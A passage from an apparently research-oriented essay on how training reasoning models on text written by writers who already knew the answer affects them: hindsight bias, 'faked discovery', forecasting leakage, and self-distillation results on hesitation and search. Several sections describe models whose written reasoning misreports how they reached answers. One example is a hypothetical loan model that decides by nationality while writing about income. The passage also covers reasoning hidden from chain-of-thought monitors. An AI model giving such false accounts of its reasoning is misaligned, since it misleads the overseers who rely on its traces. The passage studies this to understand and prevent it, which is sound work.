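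On a smaller set of questions, Peng and colleagues had a strong model answer each one three times without help and pick its best attempt. Training on these attempts gave a score of 46.7, which was higher than the 44.0 for neutral answer-shown traces but lower than the 48.2 for skeletons and the 55.1 for skeletons from the fine-tuned writer. Requests like these have no single correct answer to check, and the students trained on skeletons probably also benefited from the polished replies, so the result doesn't carry over directly to problems where the student has to find a method.

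The skeletons also show the limits of judging a trace by its structure, because a writer who has seen the answer can plan a backtracking step before doing any reasoning. The lower scores mean that the answer has less influence on the wording, but not that the writer needed to backtrack.

### Forecasters who already know the outcome

Forecasting offers another test of whether a model can set its knowledge aside. Researchers want to test models on past events because waiting for future ones takes months or years. But a model's training data may cover those events, so some researchers tell it to use only what people knew before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this works.

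One study tested nine models on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 questions were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and about 275 were settled after the latest. The researchers told the models to pretend it was the start of 2023. If the pretence worked, a model would do equally well on both groups. They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 for something that happens scores 0.01, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

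The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. In one case, a model gave a probability of 1 that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and its reasoning cited ratifications by Turkey and Hungary that came after the date it was supposed to be writing from.

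When the models wrote out their reasoning under the instruction, about 98% of the traces made no reference to later events, yet the advantage on older questions remained. The three models with reasoning training made the fewest such references but had the larger gap, 0.097 against 0.067 for the other six. Li and colleagues think this training teaches models to build acceptable arguments towards answers they remember. With only three such models, the difference could also come from what each happens to know.

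Two checks make it unlikely that the older questions were simply easier. Human forecasters' predictions from the first two weeks of each question scored nearly the same on both groups, 0.232 on the older and 0.243 on the newer. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, before the end of DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but after the end of GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could have known.

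A forecaster's knowledge of the outcome is in the model's parameters, while the writer of a rationalisation has the answer in its prompt. In both cases, the text can read as if its writer didn't know the outcome, even though the choices in it depend on that outcome. A reader who checks only for mentions of the answer would miss this.

### Hindsight bias in people

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found a similar effect in people, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about an unfamiliar historical event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four ways it might have ended. Fischhoff told some groups which outcome had occurred, but he told different groups different outcomes, so some of the reports were false. All participants then judged how likely each outcome had been, given the description. Those who had been told an outcome rated it as more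 likely than those who had been told none did, whether or not it had really occurred.

Fischhoff then asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and in another experiment to estimate how uninformed people had answered. The reported outcome still raised their estimates. They were largely unaware of its influence, so they could not correct for it. In later work, Fischhoff found that warning people about the bias and urging them to try harder did little to remove it.

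Being told the outcome also changed which facts in the description people considered relevant. In the same way, someone who writes up a contest problem with the answer key open sees the useful substitution as the natural place to start. Even if they honestly try to write as a beginner would, they would have to reconstruct how the other substitutions looked before they knew the answer.

Neither a person nor a model can reliably ignore an answer on request. But a developer can rerun the model without the answer in its prompt and observe what it tries first. This works only if the model hasn't already learned the answer in training, which is hard to guarantee for published contest problems.

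## What counts as faking discovery, and the argument that training teaches it

A model trained on text by writers who knew the answer may learn to describe attempts and checks that it never made. Faked discovery is text that presents a result as found by search or checking when no such search or checking produced it. The definition has two conditions:

1. The text attributes the result, openly or by implication, to some process, such as trying several methods or checking a calculation.
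2. That process did not produce the result. Either it never took place, or the writer would have given the same result whatever the process had turned up.

Neither condition requires an intention to deceive. A student may copy the phrase "checking this, we find" because it usually comes at that point in a solution. If the student has checked nothing, it has faked a check, even if it has no notion of misleading anyone.

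The style of a trace is a poor guide to whether the search was real. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) made small reasoning models begin their traces with particular words, and found that "Okay" led to long passages of hesitation and checking. An 8-billion-parameter model that had wrongly added 66 and 50 in base 7 as 116 got the correct 146 when its trace began with "Okay". It did the sum by converting to base 10 and back, then added the digits directly and got the same answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had named Athens as the capital of Greece when its trace began with "The". When its trace began with "Okay", it wrote that it should verify its idea and that it had read something about a "City of the North", then answered Thessaloniki. Both traces sound like checking, but only the first includes a step that could have exposed an error,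 since the second addition could have given a different result.

### Hard cases

Whether a text fakes discovery depends on what it claims about its own origin, so the same result can come with an honest report or a faked one:

| What happened | Honest report | Faked discovery |
|---|---|---|
| An expert recognised the answer at once | "This is a known result", followed by a proof | A story about methods the expert tried first |
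| A model searched internally and wrote nothing down | The answer alone | A description of some other search |
| A model guessed and was lucky | "My guess is the second substitution" | "Having tried all three, I choose the second" |
| A model remembered the solution | The proof, presented as a proof | The proof with invented dead ends before it |
| A writer searched for a week and tidied the report | The successful route without the failures | A claim that the successful route was the first one tried |

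The expert probably recognizes the answer because of years of earlier work, so crediting the answer to a search made on the spot is still false. A proof differs because it gives readers grounds to accept a result and usually doesn't describe how anyone found it. Testing a guess also makes it more than a guess, provided the writer would have dropped it if the test had failed.

Silent search is the hardest case because it leaves no written record. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) observed it in Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs its internal state through the same layers many times before it produces a word. For each of 260 multiple-choice questions, they read off the model's preferred answer after each of 30 passes through those layers. Asked what starfish are, the model first spread its probability over all four options,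 then leaned towards "fish", then switched to "echinoderm". It made at least one such switch on 32% of the questions, and 52% of the switches ended at the correct answer. If the model writes only "echinoderm" after such a search, it has left the search out of its answer, which isn't the same as faking one.

Silent search may become more common. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with better pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that models of the usual design, which have a fixed number of layers, must pass long chains of dependent steps through their written text. So if such a model answers a question that needs a long chain without writing any of it, the answer more likely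 came from memory or luck than from silent search.

### False facts and missing causes

Faked discovery is a false account of where a result came from, though the result may be true. GPT-4's claim that 13 × 745 = 9677, described earlier, is an ordinary factual error, which anyone can catch by multiplying. A reader would need to know what the model did to refute a claim like "I tried all three substitutions".

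An explanation can also mislead by omission. A forecaster who remembers how an election ended may give sound arguments for that outcome without mentioning the memory, which hides a cause of the forecast but doesn't invent one. If the forecaster also falsely writes that the polls changed their mind, the account is both incomplete and faked. Leakage is different because a student that cites a "reference solution" it has never seen is inventing a source, but not necessarily pretending to have searched for the answer.

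### The argument and its missing premise

The argument that training on hindsight teaches faked discovery has four premises:

1. The demonstration depends on information that the student lacks.
2. Training rewards the student for matching the demonstration.
3. The student cannot recover the missing information from its input.
4. Nothing else in training penalises the unsupported step.

The conclusion is that the student learns the form of discovery without the work.

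The argument shows only that the student will take unsupported steps. The student will learn to fake discovery only if the demonstrations also sound like discovery. A student trained on terse proofs will write terse proofs, some of them wrong, and will seldom claim to have explored anything. The risk of faked discovery is greater when developers ask a writer who already knows the answer to sound like someone solving the problem for the first time, as Mendes and colleagues did.

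### When the solution is also the method

Knowing the answer makes little difference to how people write up simple problems. Xiang and colleagues accept that for routine algebra, counting and basic geometry, the printed steps are also the steps that find the answer. One of their examples is the value of

(x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π.

Factoring the denominator as x(x² − 1) and cancelling leaves (x + 1)/x − 1/x, which is 1. The form of the expression suggests each step, so a writer who had seen the answer would take the same steps as one who hadn't.

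Xiang and colleagues also compare the lengths of human and model solutions to contest problems. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, wrote about as much as human solvers on the easiest problems and far more on the hardest. They take this as a sign that human solutions to hard problems leave out most of the work. The evidence is indirect, because they also found that such models repeat themselves a great deal.

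The premise still holds if it applies to individual steps instead of whole solutions. Nguyen and colleagues define a "fork in the road" as a point where several continuations are viable and the text so far doesn't contain enough information to choose between them. A solution may have fifty routine steps and a single fork, such as the halving line in the windmill proof, and the argument then concerns only the fork.

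### When training rewards the answer

Reinforcement learning from checkable answers doesn't reward a student for matching anyone's text. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove how much difference this can make in a simplified setting, where reasoning is a walk through a graph. W branches lead away from a fork, and the target lies at the end of one of them. Each branch has K stages, and L parallel edges cross each stage. A walker that reaches the wrong end has to return to the fork, but at every stage L edges lead forward again and only one leads back.

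They compare two ways of training the walker:

- Imitation uses only shortest paths to the target. The walker learns to go forward almost every time. Its behaviour when retreating stays as it was before training, because no demonstration ever includes a retreat. The expected time to find the target grows like W·Lᴷ.
- Reinforcement learning uses the walker's own attempts, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for every step. The walker learns to keep going forward on the way out and to keep going back on the way home. The expected time grows like W·K.

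In Wei and Kim's simulation with W = K = 15 and L = 5, the walker trained by reinforcement settled at about 900 steps, while W·Lᴷ is about 460 billion. They also prove that imitation works well if the demonstrations are that walker's traces, including its retreats, so imitation itself is not the obstacle.

This walker is a table of probabilities rather than a language model, and it has no information about which target it should reach. Every walk eventually reaches its target, so only the penalty on length provides a useful training signal. The theorem shows that outcome-based training can teach backtracking, but not that a language model will learn it from a reward for correct answers alone.

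The premise about matching still holds for fine-tuning on written solutions and for on-policy self-distillation. Imitation also affects what reinforcement learning can achieve afterwards. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) reports that a model's initial tendency to verify and backtrack helps determine how much it improves under reinforcement learning. A little fine-tuning on these habits was enough for models that had lacked them to make large gains.

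### When the question determines the answer

Because a math question determines its answer, the student could in principle do the missing work itself. Nguyen and colleagues used problems made of simple definitions to test whether it does. In a much shorter version, a = 3, b = a + 2, c = a + 5 and x = c + 1, and the task is to find x. Working back from x shows that the right first step is to compute c and ignore b. In the real problems, two ten-step chains led away from the starting variable.

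Two small models were trained on 6,400 solutions that began at the starting variable and followed the correct chain without explaining why it was correct. As training went on, the models solved more problems on a single attempt. But the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed rose and then fell, because the models committed to one chain. By the end they were highly confident in their choice, whether it was right or wrong. Listing the definitions in a different order could change which chain they chose.

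The premise is false as stated, because all the information was in the prompt. The student had no reason to do the work before the step that needed it. To fit the experiment, the premise should say that the student cannot recover the missing information in the computation it performs before it has to choose.

A change to the data supports this reading. When each solution began by listing the variables that the target depends on, back to the fork, the smaller model solved 93% of problems on a single attempt and almost all of them at least once in 32 attempts. Writing that list requires tracing the chain backward from the target, which is the search that the original solutions left out. A line that only stated a reason, such as "this branch looks promising", would presumably have helped little.

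Nguyen and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to models that had trained briefly on the unexplained solutions. The same loss of variety appeared, which suggests that rewarding correct answers doesn't automatically supply what the demonstrations left out.

### Steps that cost nothing

A student that guesses among three substitutions is wrong two times out of three. If training then rewards only correct answers, it penalises the unsupported step, because most guesses earn no reward. This is a good objection to the fourth premise whenever the step decides the answer. It doesn't apply to a false "I have checked this" that leaves the answer unchanged, because the reward is the same with or without the claim.

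Reinforcement learning can even make such text more likely. When an attempt succeeds, the update raises the probability of the whole attempt, including passages that contributed nothing. Suppose a model decides on loan applications, and the reward secretly depends on the applicant's nationality. In one successful attempt, the model weighs the applicant's income at length and then approves the loan. Training reinforces the discussion along with the decision. The model may later learn to decide from nationality in its internal computation, but still write about income because nothing discourages it. The written reasoning is then vestigial, meaning that it is left over from training and no longer affects the answer. It also meets the definition of faked discovery, because the model presents its decision as the result of weighing income but would have made the same decision whatever the income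 was.

An older experiment shows that training on reasoning can improve a model that does no written reasoning before it answers. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained small models to answer multiple-choice questions with explanations written by a larger model. They placed the explanation either before or after the answer. GPT-2's results on one set of everyday questions were:

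| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% |
| Explanation, then answer | 67.2% |
| Answer, then explanation | 70.9% |
| Answer, then explanation with its words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 34.6% |

An explanation that follows the answer cannot have helped to produce it. The gain must have come from training on the explanations, and training on scrambled ones produced nearly as large a gain. But the last row shows that scrambled text placed before the answer greatly reduced performance, so we can't conclude that text before an answer generally has no effect on it. The conclusion is also limited because the models were small and the questions needed little reasoning. On problems that require a long chain of written steps, at least some of the text must help produce the answer, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues.

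A penalty on length would discourage useless passages, but it would also penalise honest checks that happen to confirm what the model already had.

### Ordinary writing as hindsight

In a wider version of the argument, the informed demonstrator is anyone who writes up finished work. Proofs, papers and textbooks come after the discovery, so a model trained on them learns from people who already knew the answer.

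The biologist Peter Medawar (1964) made a similar complaint about scientists in a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* He answered yes, meaning that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work, not that they misstate facts. The results section lists observations as if the scientist had no idea what to expect, and the scientist interprets them only in the discussion at the end. Medawar thought scientists start with a guess, which determines which experiments they run and which observations matter. He proposed putting the discussion first.

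By the definition used here, the experiments and findings in such a paper are real, but the implied story that the theory grew out of the data is faked. The format produces this story without anyone having to intend it, and Medawar noted that editors often insist on the format.

Medawar made an exception for deduction, where he thought a single process could both find a theorem and prove it. The windmill problem is a counterexample, or at least shows that the exception is narrow. Its proof is a deduction that readers can check line by line, but hardly anyone could find it in that order. Xiang and colleagues represent the true origin of such a solution as

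q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a),

where q is the question, the z's are thoughts that nobody wrote down, the s's are the printed steps and a is the answer. The solution s = (s₁, …, sₙ) emerges as a whole once the thinking is done. A model trained on questions and solutions has to learn

p(s, a | q) = Σ p(s, a | z, q) p(z | q), summed over all possible sequences of thoughts z.

To predict even the first printed step well, the model would have to account for the entire missing search, which Xiang and colleagues argue can be arbitrarily hard. They call the missing thoughts "Meta Chain-of-Thought" and propose training models to write them out.

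The wide version supports only the conclusion that ordinary text gives models few examples of search, not that it teaches them to pretend. Most proofs and textbooks leave the search out without faking one, because they make no claim about how anyone found the result. Some text does record the search, since people also write forum threads, lab notebooks and drafts while they are still working.

### Models that learn to search

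If the problem is a shortage of examples, developers can supply more. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stream of Search (SoS)* for Countdown, a game where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can make 25 from 2, 3, 5 and 10 with (10 − 5) × (3 + 2). They had simple search programs attempt 500,000 problems and recorded each whole search, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions. Only about 57% of the searches found a solution.

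A 250-million-parameter model trained on these records solved 51% of new problems, while the same kind of model trained on a perfect solution to every problem solved 26%. The searching model had seen far fewer correct solutions, but it also wrote much more text per problem, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation. After further training on correctness, such models solved 36% of a set of training problems that the search programs had left unsolved, including some that none of the programs could solve.

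More recent results on reinforcement learning are encouraging but mixed. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning failed on Sudoku, both alone and after a warm-up on short solutions. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines small models that solve puzzles by writing out sequences of moves. Reinforcement learning led them to consider more alternatives at each point but hardly changed the maximum depth of their search, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

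Even search traces can be hindsight text, produced with knowledge of the right path. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* creates detours by deliberately choosing a wrong step and then retrying. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) takes a failed search, inserts the next step of a known solution and lets the model continue from there, to mimic how the model would have discovered the solution.

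A staged detour can still teach real backtracking if the text shows why the branch failed. In Countdown, a branch has failed when the numbers run out and the total misses the target, so the student can learn to backtrack at that point. If the text contains no such sign, only someone who knows the answer can tell when to backtrack. The student can then learn how often writers backtrack and what they say when they do, but not when to backtrack.

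## Whether trained students stop searching

A teacher with the solution in its prompt has little reason to hesitate, try alternatives or turn back. A student that imitates this teacher may stop doing these things too, even though it still needs to. Most of the evidence comes from on-policy self-distillation, and the results seem to conflict. In some experiments, students expressed less doubt and solved fewer problems. In others, they improved, even when the teacher had the solution to a different problem.

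### How on-policy self-distillation works

Of the model's two copies, the teacher usually stays frozen while training changes the student. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student receives a problem x and writes an attempt y.
2. The teacher receives the problem, its solution c and the student's attempt. It writes nothing, but at each position in the attempt it gives a probability to every possible next token.
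3. A program compares the two models' probabilities at each position and adds up the differences.
4. Training adjusts the student to make this total smaller.

In symbols, the loss is

L = Σₜ D(P_T(· | x, c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ P_S(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where P_T and P_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities and D is the KL divergence. Some versions reverse the order of the two models or mix both orders.

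Suppose that at some point the student would write "Wait" with probability 0.3 and "So" with probability 0.7, while the teacher, knowing the solution, gives them 0.05 and 0.95. This position adds

0.05 log₂(0.05/0.3) + 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.7) = −0.13 + 0.42 = 0.29 bits

to the loss, and training makes "Wait" less likely.

The early results were good. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three Qwen3 models and several sets of contest problems. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) reports that it matched or beat reinforcement learning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes similar successes for SDPO, a version by Hübotter and colleagues. SDPO was more accurate than GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning from checkable answers, on science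 questions, tool use and programming. Its answers were also much shorter and contained fewer hesitation markers.

### How a solution changes the writing

Before any training, Kim and colleagues measured how a solution changes a model's writing. They took 100 math problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, had solved in one to four of eight attempts. They counted ten hesitation markers in its responses: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". The full solution was an earlier correct response, including its reasoning trace. The last column below shows the number of markers divided by response length.

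| What the prompt contained besides the problem | Correct | Tokens | Markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The final write-up without the reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution in the prompt, the number of markers fell by 95%. Most of this drop came from the shorter text, but the number per 1,000 tokens also fell by two thirds. Putting the final write-up in the prompt had a much smaller effect, even though it more than doubled the accuracy. The model therefore hesitates much less when it has a complete line of reasoning to follow, but knowing the result doesn't remove most of the hesitation by itself.

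Kim and colleagues also tried telling the model to solve the problem from scratch and to include as much uncertainty as possible. With the full solution in view, it still wrote only 31.4 markers in 3,098 tokens. Using this prompt for the teacher during training made the student's responses somewhat longer but did not prevent a large loss of accuracy.

### Correct traces that make a model worse

To test whether the change in writing matters, Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses that it had written without help, and separately on 800 correct ones written with the full solution in view. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME 2024), its accuracy was 54.8% before training, 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and 20.2% after training on the solution-guided ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier problems, the three figures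 were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%.

Since the same model wrote both sets and every answer was correct, correctness alone doesn't make a trace good training material. The drop is much too large to be noise. But the unaided responses averaged about 12,000 tokens and the guided ones about 2,000. A student can learn from the guided set to stop early, to leave out steps or to express less doubt, and the experiment can't separate these effects. A set of short unaided responses would have helped to separate them.

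On-policy training gave a similar result. Kim and colleagues trained several models on about 14,000 math problems with either GRPO or SDPO. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, SDPO lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 41% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 46% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% for Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's score from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the reasoning trace from the teacher's copy of the solution made SDPO's drops in accuracy smaller.

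The drop in hesitation also appeared when a separate model counted every expression of doubt, not just the ten chosen words. The count was 21.4 per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO. SDPO also made the DeepSeek model more certain, lowering the average entropy of its next-token probabilities from 0.378 to 0.248, while GRPO raised it to 0.401. In Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode off, however, SDPO left the entropy almost unchanged (0.100 before and 0.099 after).

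### Penalising the markers directly

The results so far show only that fewer markers and lower accuracy occurred together. To test whether one causes the other, Kim and colleagues penalised the markers during ordinary GRPO training, with no informed teacher. In GRPO, every token in an attempt normally gets the attempt's score relative to the average. They set this score to −0.5 or lower wherever the model had written one of the ten markers, even in successful attempts, so training always made the model less likely to write them.

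The model wrote shorter responses and solved fewer problems than with ordinary GRPO, although the decline was smaller than under SDPO. Suppressing hesitation can therefore reduce accuracy even without privileged information. Kim and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller because a list of ten words misses many expressions of doubt.

This is the most direct causal evidence available, but the penalty also gave the model a false signal at many positions in every correct attempt. A control that penalised ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would show how much of the damage came from the false signal. Without that control, the test supports a causal role for the markers but doesn't show how much of SDPO's damage they explain.

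### Narrow and broad training sets

SDPO did very well in chemistry while reducing hesitation, which is puzzling if hesitation is useful. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of problems. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test questions were of the same types. The programming set had 131 problems, which were used for both training and testing, with some test cases held back. A model that is trained repeatedly on the same kind of problem can learn one efficient procedure for it and has little need to explore.

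They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 math problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, and its responses were up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On new contest problems, SDPO did worst after training on the smallest sets, while GRPO improved as the sets grew.

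These results are consistent with the early successes. They are also consistent with the simpler explanation that a student trained repeatedly on a few problems memorises how to solve them. In either case, a high score on familiar problems isn't evidence that the student can still search.

### The same student with two teachers

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models that already write long reasoning traces. They used 15,000 math problems and put the full solution in the teacher's prompt. They then tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Each test has 30 problems, and the models attempted every problem 16 times. The table gives the average over the three tests and three training runs.

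| Model | Before | After | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 31.3% | −5.8 (−8.4 to −3.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.6% | −5.5 (−8.1 to −3.1) |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −5.7 (−8.4 to −3.3) |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.1% | −3.9 (−6.4 to −1.3) |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 59.8% | −1.4 (−3.1 to 0.2) |

All 15 training runs ended below the starting accuracy. The evidence for a drop is clear for the four Qwen models, but the OLMo result could be due to chance.

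One possible cause is the length of the training attempts. Kaur and colleagues stopped these at 4,096 tokens but allowed 38,912 in the tests, so the students might have lost the ability to write long traces. To check this, they trained Qwen3-1.7B under the same limit with a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B. The student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher had only the problem, but fell from 37.2% to 35.0% when the teacher also had the solution.

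The short attempts can't be the whole cause, because both teachers scored attempts of the same length. The two-point rise is uncertain, since its interval runs from −0.1 to 4.2. The difference between the teachers is more certain, as the informed teacher's student scored 4.2 points lower than the other teacher's student, with an interval from 1.9 to 6.5.

The student of the informed teacher was less accurate on a single attempt than the student of the uninformed teacher, but with 16 attempts per problem it solved almost as many of the 90 problems at least once, 61 compared with 62. It also gave slightly more distinct answers per problem, 6.7 compared with 6.0. This experiment therefore doesn't show that the student lost the ability to find solutions.

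Two more comparisons narrow down the cause. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the whole solution. When Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on attempts written with reasoning mode off, its accuracy in reasoning mode stayed at 59%, compared with 53% after training on attempts written with reasoning mode on.

Kaur and colleagues also conclude that the method helps ordinary chat models more reliably than reasoning models, but their experiment on the arithmetic game Countdown supports this only weakly. Averaged over Countdown and the three contests, two chat models each gained 0.6 points and one reasoning model lost 1.1 points, but none of these changes is distinguishable from zero. The only clear change was a gain of 1.6 points for OLMo-7B-Think, a reasoning model.

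### Forks, locks and the word "wait"

To explain the losses, Kaur and colleagues examined the teacher's probabilities at each position in a trace. They call a position a fork if the most likely next token has a probability below 0.25, so the reasoning could continue in several ways. A position is a lock if that probability is above 0.65 and the next token is nearly settled, as in the middle of a calculation. Unlike Nguyen and colleagues' definition of a "fork in the road", this definition of a fork depends only on how uncertain the model is.

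For Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode, forks made up 8.3% of positions in a typical trace when the teacher had only the problem, and 3.5% when it also had a solution. The share of locks rose from 69% to 77%. In a chat version of the same model, forks stayed near 6% and locks near 78%. Kaur and colleagues call the loss of forks "fork suppression".

A teacher that knows the solution should be more certain about what comes next, so its probabilities should have fewer forks. This becomes a problem if the student learns the same certainty. The measurements also covered up to 3,072 tokens of each trace without the solution, but only up to 1,536 with it. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference in forks, because it would have affected the chat model too.

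They then looked at what the teacher's scores do to individual words. For a token yₜ that the student wrote, the sign of

log P_T(yₜ) − log P_S(yₜ)

shows whether the teacher finds the token more or less likely than the student does. A positive value encourages the student to write it again in that situation, and a negative value discourages it. Kaur and colleagues scored the same attempts with an informed and an uninformed teacher. In one attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the student had written "But wait". The informed teacher gave these two words values of −1.96 and −4.97, which means it considered "wait" about 144 times less likely than the student did. In an attempt that reached the right answer, it gave one "but" a value of −12.70. The uninformed teacher tended to support such words, so the solution had reversed the sign.

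These are selected passages, but the trained students show a similar difference. Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens before training, 3.79 times after training with the uninformed teacher and 2.54 times after training with the informed one.

Another of their experiments suggests that most of the learning takes place outside the hesitation markers. When they applied the uninformed teacher's corrections only at those markers, the student reached 38.5%. It reached 38.6% with corrections at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens, and 39.2% with corrections everywhere. Many decisions in a proof come at ordinary words and symbols, so a list of markers captures only some of them.

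Kaur and colleagues state that these measurements do not establish a cause. Fork suppression occurs together with the loss of accuracy, but it may not be the main reason for it.

### Solutions to other problems

If the method works by passing on what the solution says, a solution to some other problem should be useless. Ichihara and colleagues tested this by giving the teacher a different problem with its solution, and telling it that this was only an example and not a hint. Everything else stayed the same. They used AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT, with 48 attempts per problem. Averaged over the three contests, the results were:

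- Qwen3-1.7B scored 36.9% before training, 40.5% with the right solutions and 41.2% with solutions to other problems.
- Qwen3-4B scored 18.7%, 23.1% and 26.1%.
- Qwen3-8B scored 20.4%, 31.1% and 41.4%.

The two larger models had reasoning mode off throughout, which is why they started lower than the smallest one.

Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found the same pattern in a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B. The student averaged 35.6% on four math benchmarks before training, 59.5% after training with a teacher that had the right solutions, and 67.6% when the teacher had solutions to other problems instead. When the teacher was in reasoning mode and had no solution, the student reached 60.3%, slightly more than when the same teacher had the right solution.

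These results show that a gain need not come from the content of the right solution. For the smallest model, a likely source is the teacher's reasoning mode, which was on for the teacher and off for the student during training. The student could learn from this difference even if neither had the solution. In Ichihara and colleagues' control with no extra text, Qwen3-1.7B reached 41.0%, as high as with any solution. When they turned on reasoning mode for both student and teacher, the gain on AIME 2024 disappeared.

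For the larger models the explanation is less clear. Ichihara and colleagues varied the text in the teacher's prompt for Qwen3-4B, again with reasoning mode off for both copies:

| What the teacher had besides the problem | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 18.7% |
| Nothing | 0.8% |
| The final answer | 15.3% |
| The right solution | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other math problems | 26.1% |
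| One algebra solution, the same every time | 28.5% |
| The same algebra solution with an error in it | 29.6% |
| A worked solution of 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |

Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a substantial worked example in mathematics gets the teacher to write in a useful way, even if the example is wrong or irrelevant. But in the row with no extra text, the student's accuracy fell almost to zero. This is strange because the teacher and student start out identical there, so the student should have nothing to learn.

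The form of the loss may explain this. For Qwen3-4B, Ichihara and colleagues capped the divergence at one millionth. In the version of the method Zhang and colleagues describe, the cap limits the contribution of each possible next token separately. In the earlier example, "So" contributes 0.42 bits and "Wait" contributes −0.13. With so low a cap, the contribution of "So" becomes a tiny constant, and training can lower the loss only by making the contribution of "Wait" more negative. To do that, it makes the student more likely to write "Wait", which would move the student away from the teacher.

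If the cap works this way, small accidental differences between two identical models would grow, which could produce the collapse in the second row. A teacher that discourages hesitation could also make the student hesitate more. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. Still, both studies used caps this low or lower when neither copy was in reasoning mode, so their largest gains may not come from imitating the teacher. The experiments with Qwen3-1.7B used a much higher cap, which would have this effect only where the two copies disagree strongly.

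The gains are also weak evidence about whether a student can search for new solutions. For Qwen3-1.7B, Ichihara and colleagues sorted the 90 problems by how often the untrained model had solved them in 48 attempts. Training with solutions to other problems mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. It added about seven successes on problems the model had solved 25 to 36 times, but only 0.14 on those it had never solved.

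Longer training was harmful here too. The smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.4% at 100 steps to 51.4% at 400, although the teacher never had the solution to the problem it was scoring. Accuracy can therefore fall late in training without the student absorbing hidden solutions, which weakens Yang and colleagues' proposal that memorisation causes the decline.

The figures in both sets of experiments are uncertain. Ichihara and colleagues trained each condition only once, and their error estimates cover the randomness of the attempts but not of the training. With 30 problems per contest, differences of one or two points mean little. The ten-point lead of unrelated solutions in Qwen3-8B is harder to dismiss, especially since Shrestha and Tessier found a similar lead. But in two single runs with Qwen3-1.7B, Zhang and colleagues found that unrelated solutions gave about two points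 less than the right ones. So the content of the solution can matter, even where most of the gain doesn't depend on it.

### Short attempts and long attempts

Zhang and colleagues built the AMPLE-MATH data set to separate the effect of the solution from that of the training method. It has 5,319 problems, each with six versions of the solution that end in the same answer. The shortest version gives only the answer and averages 13 tokens, while the longest is a full reasoning trace and averages 4,916. As described earlier, most of the gain in Qwen3-1.7B appeared even when the teacher was given none of the six versions.

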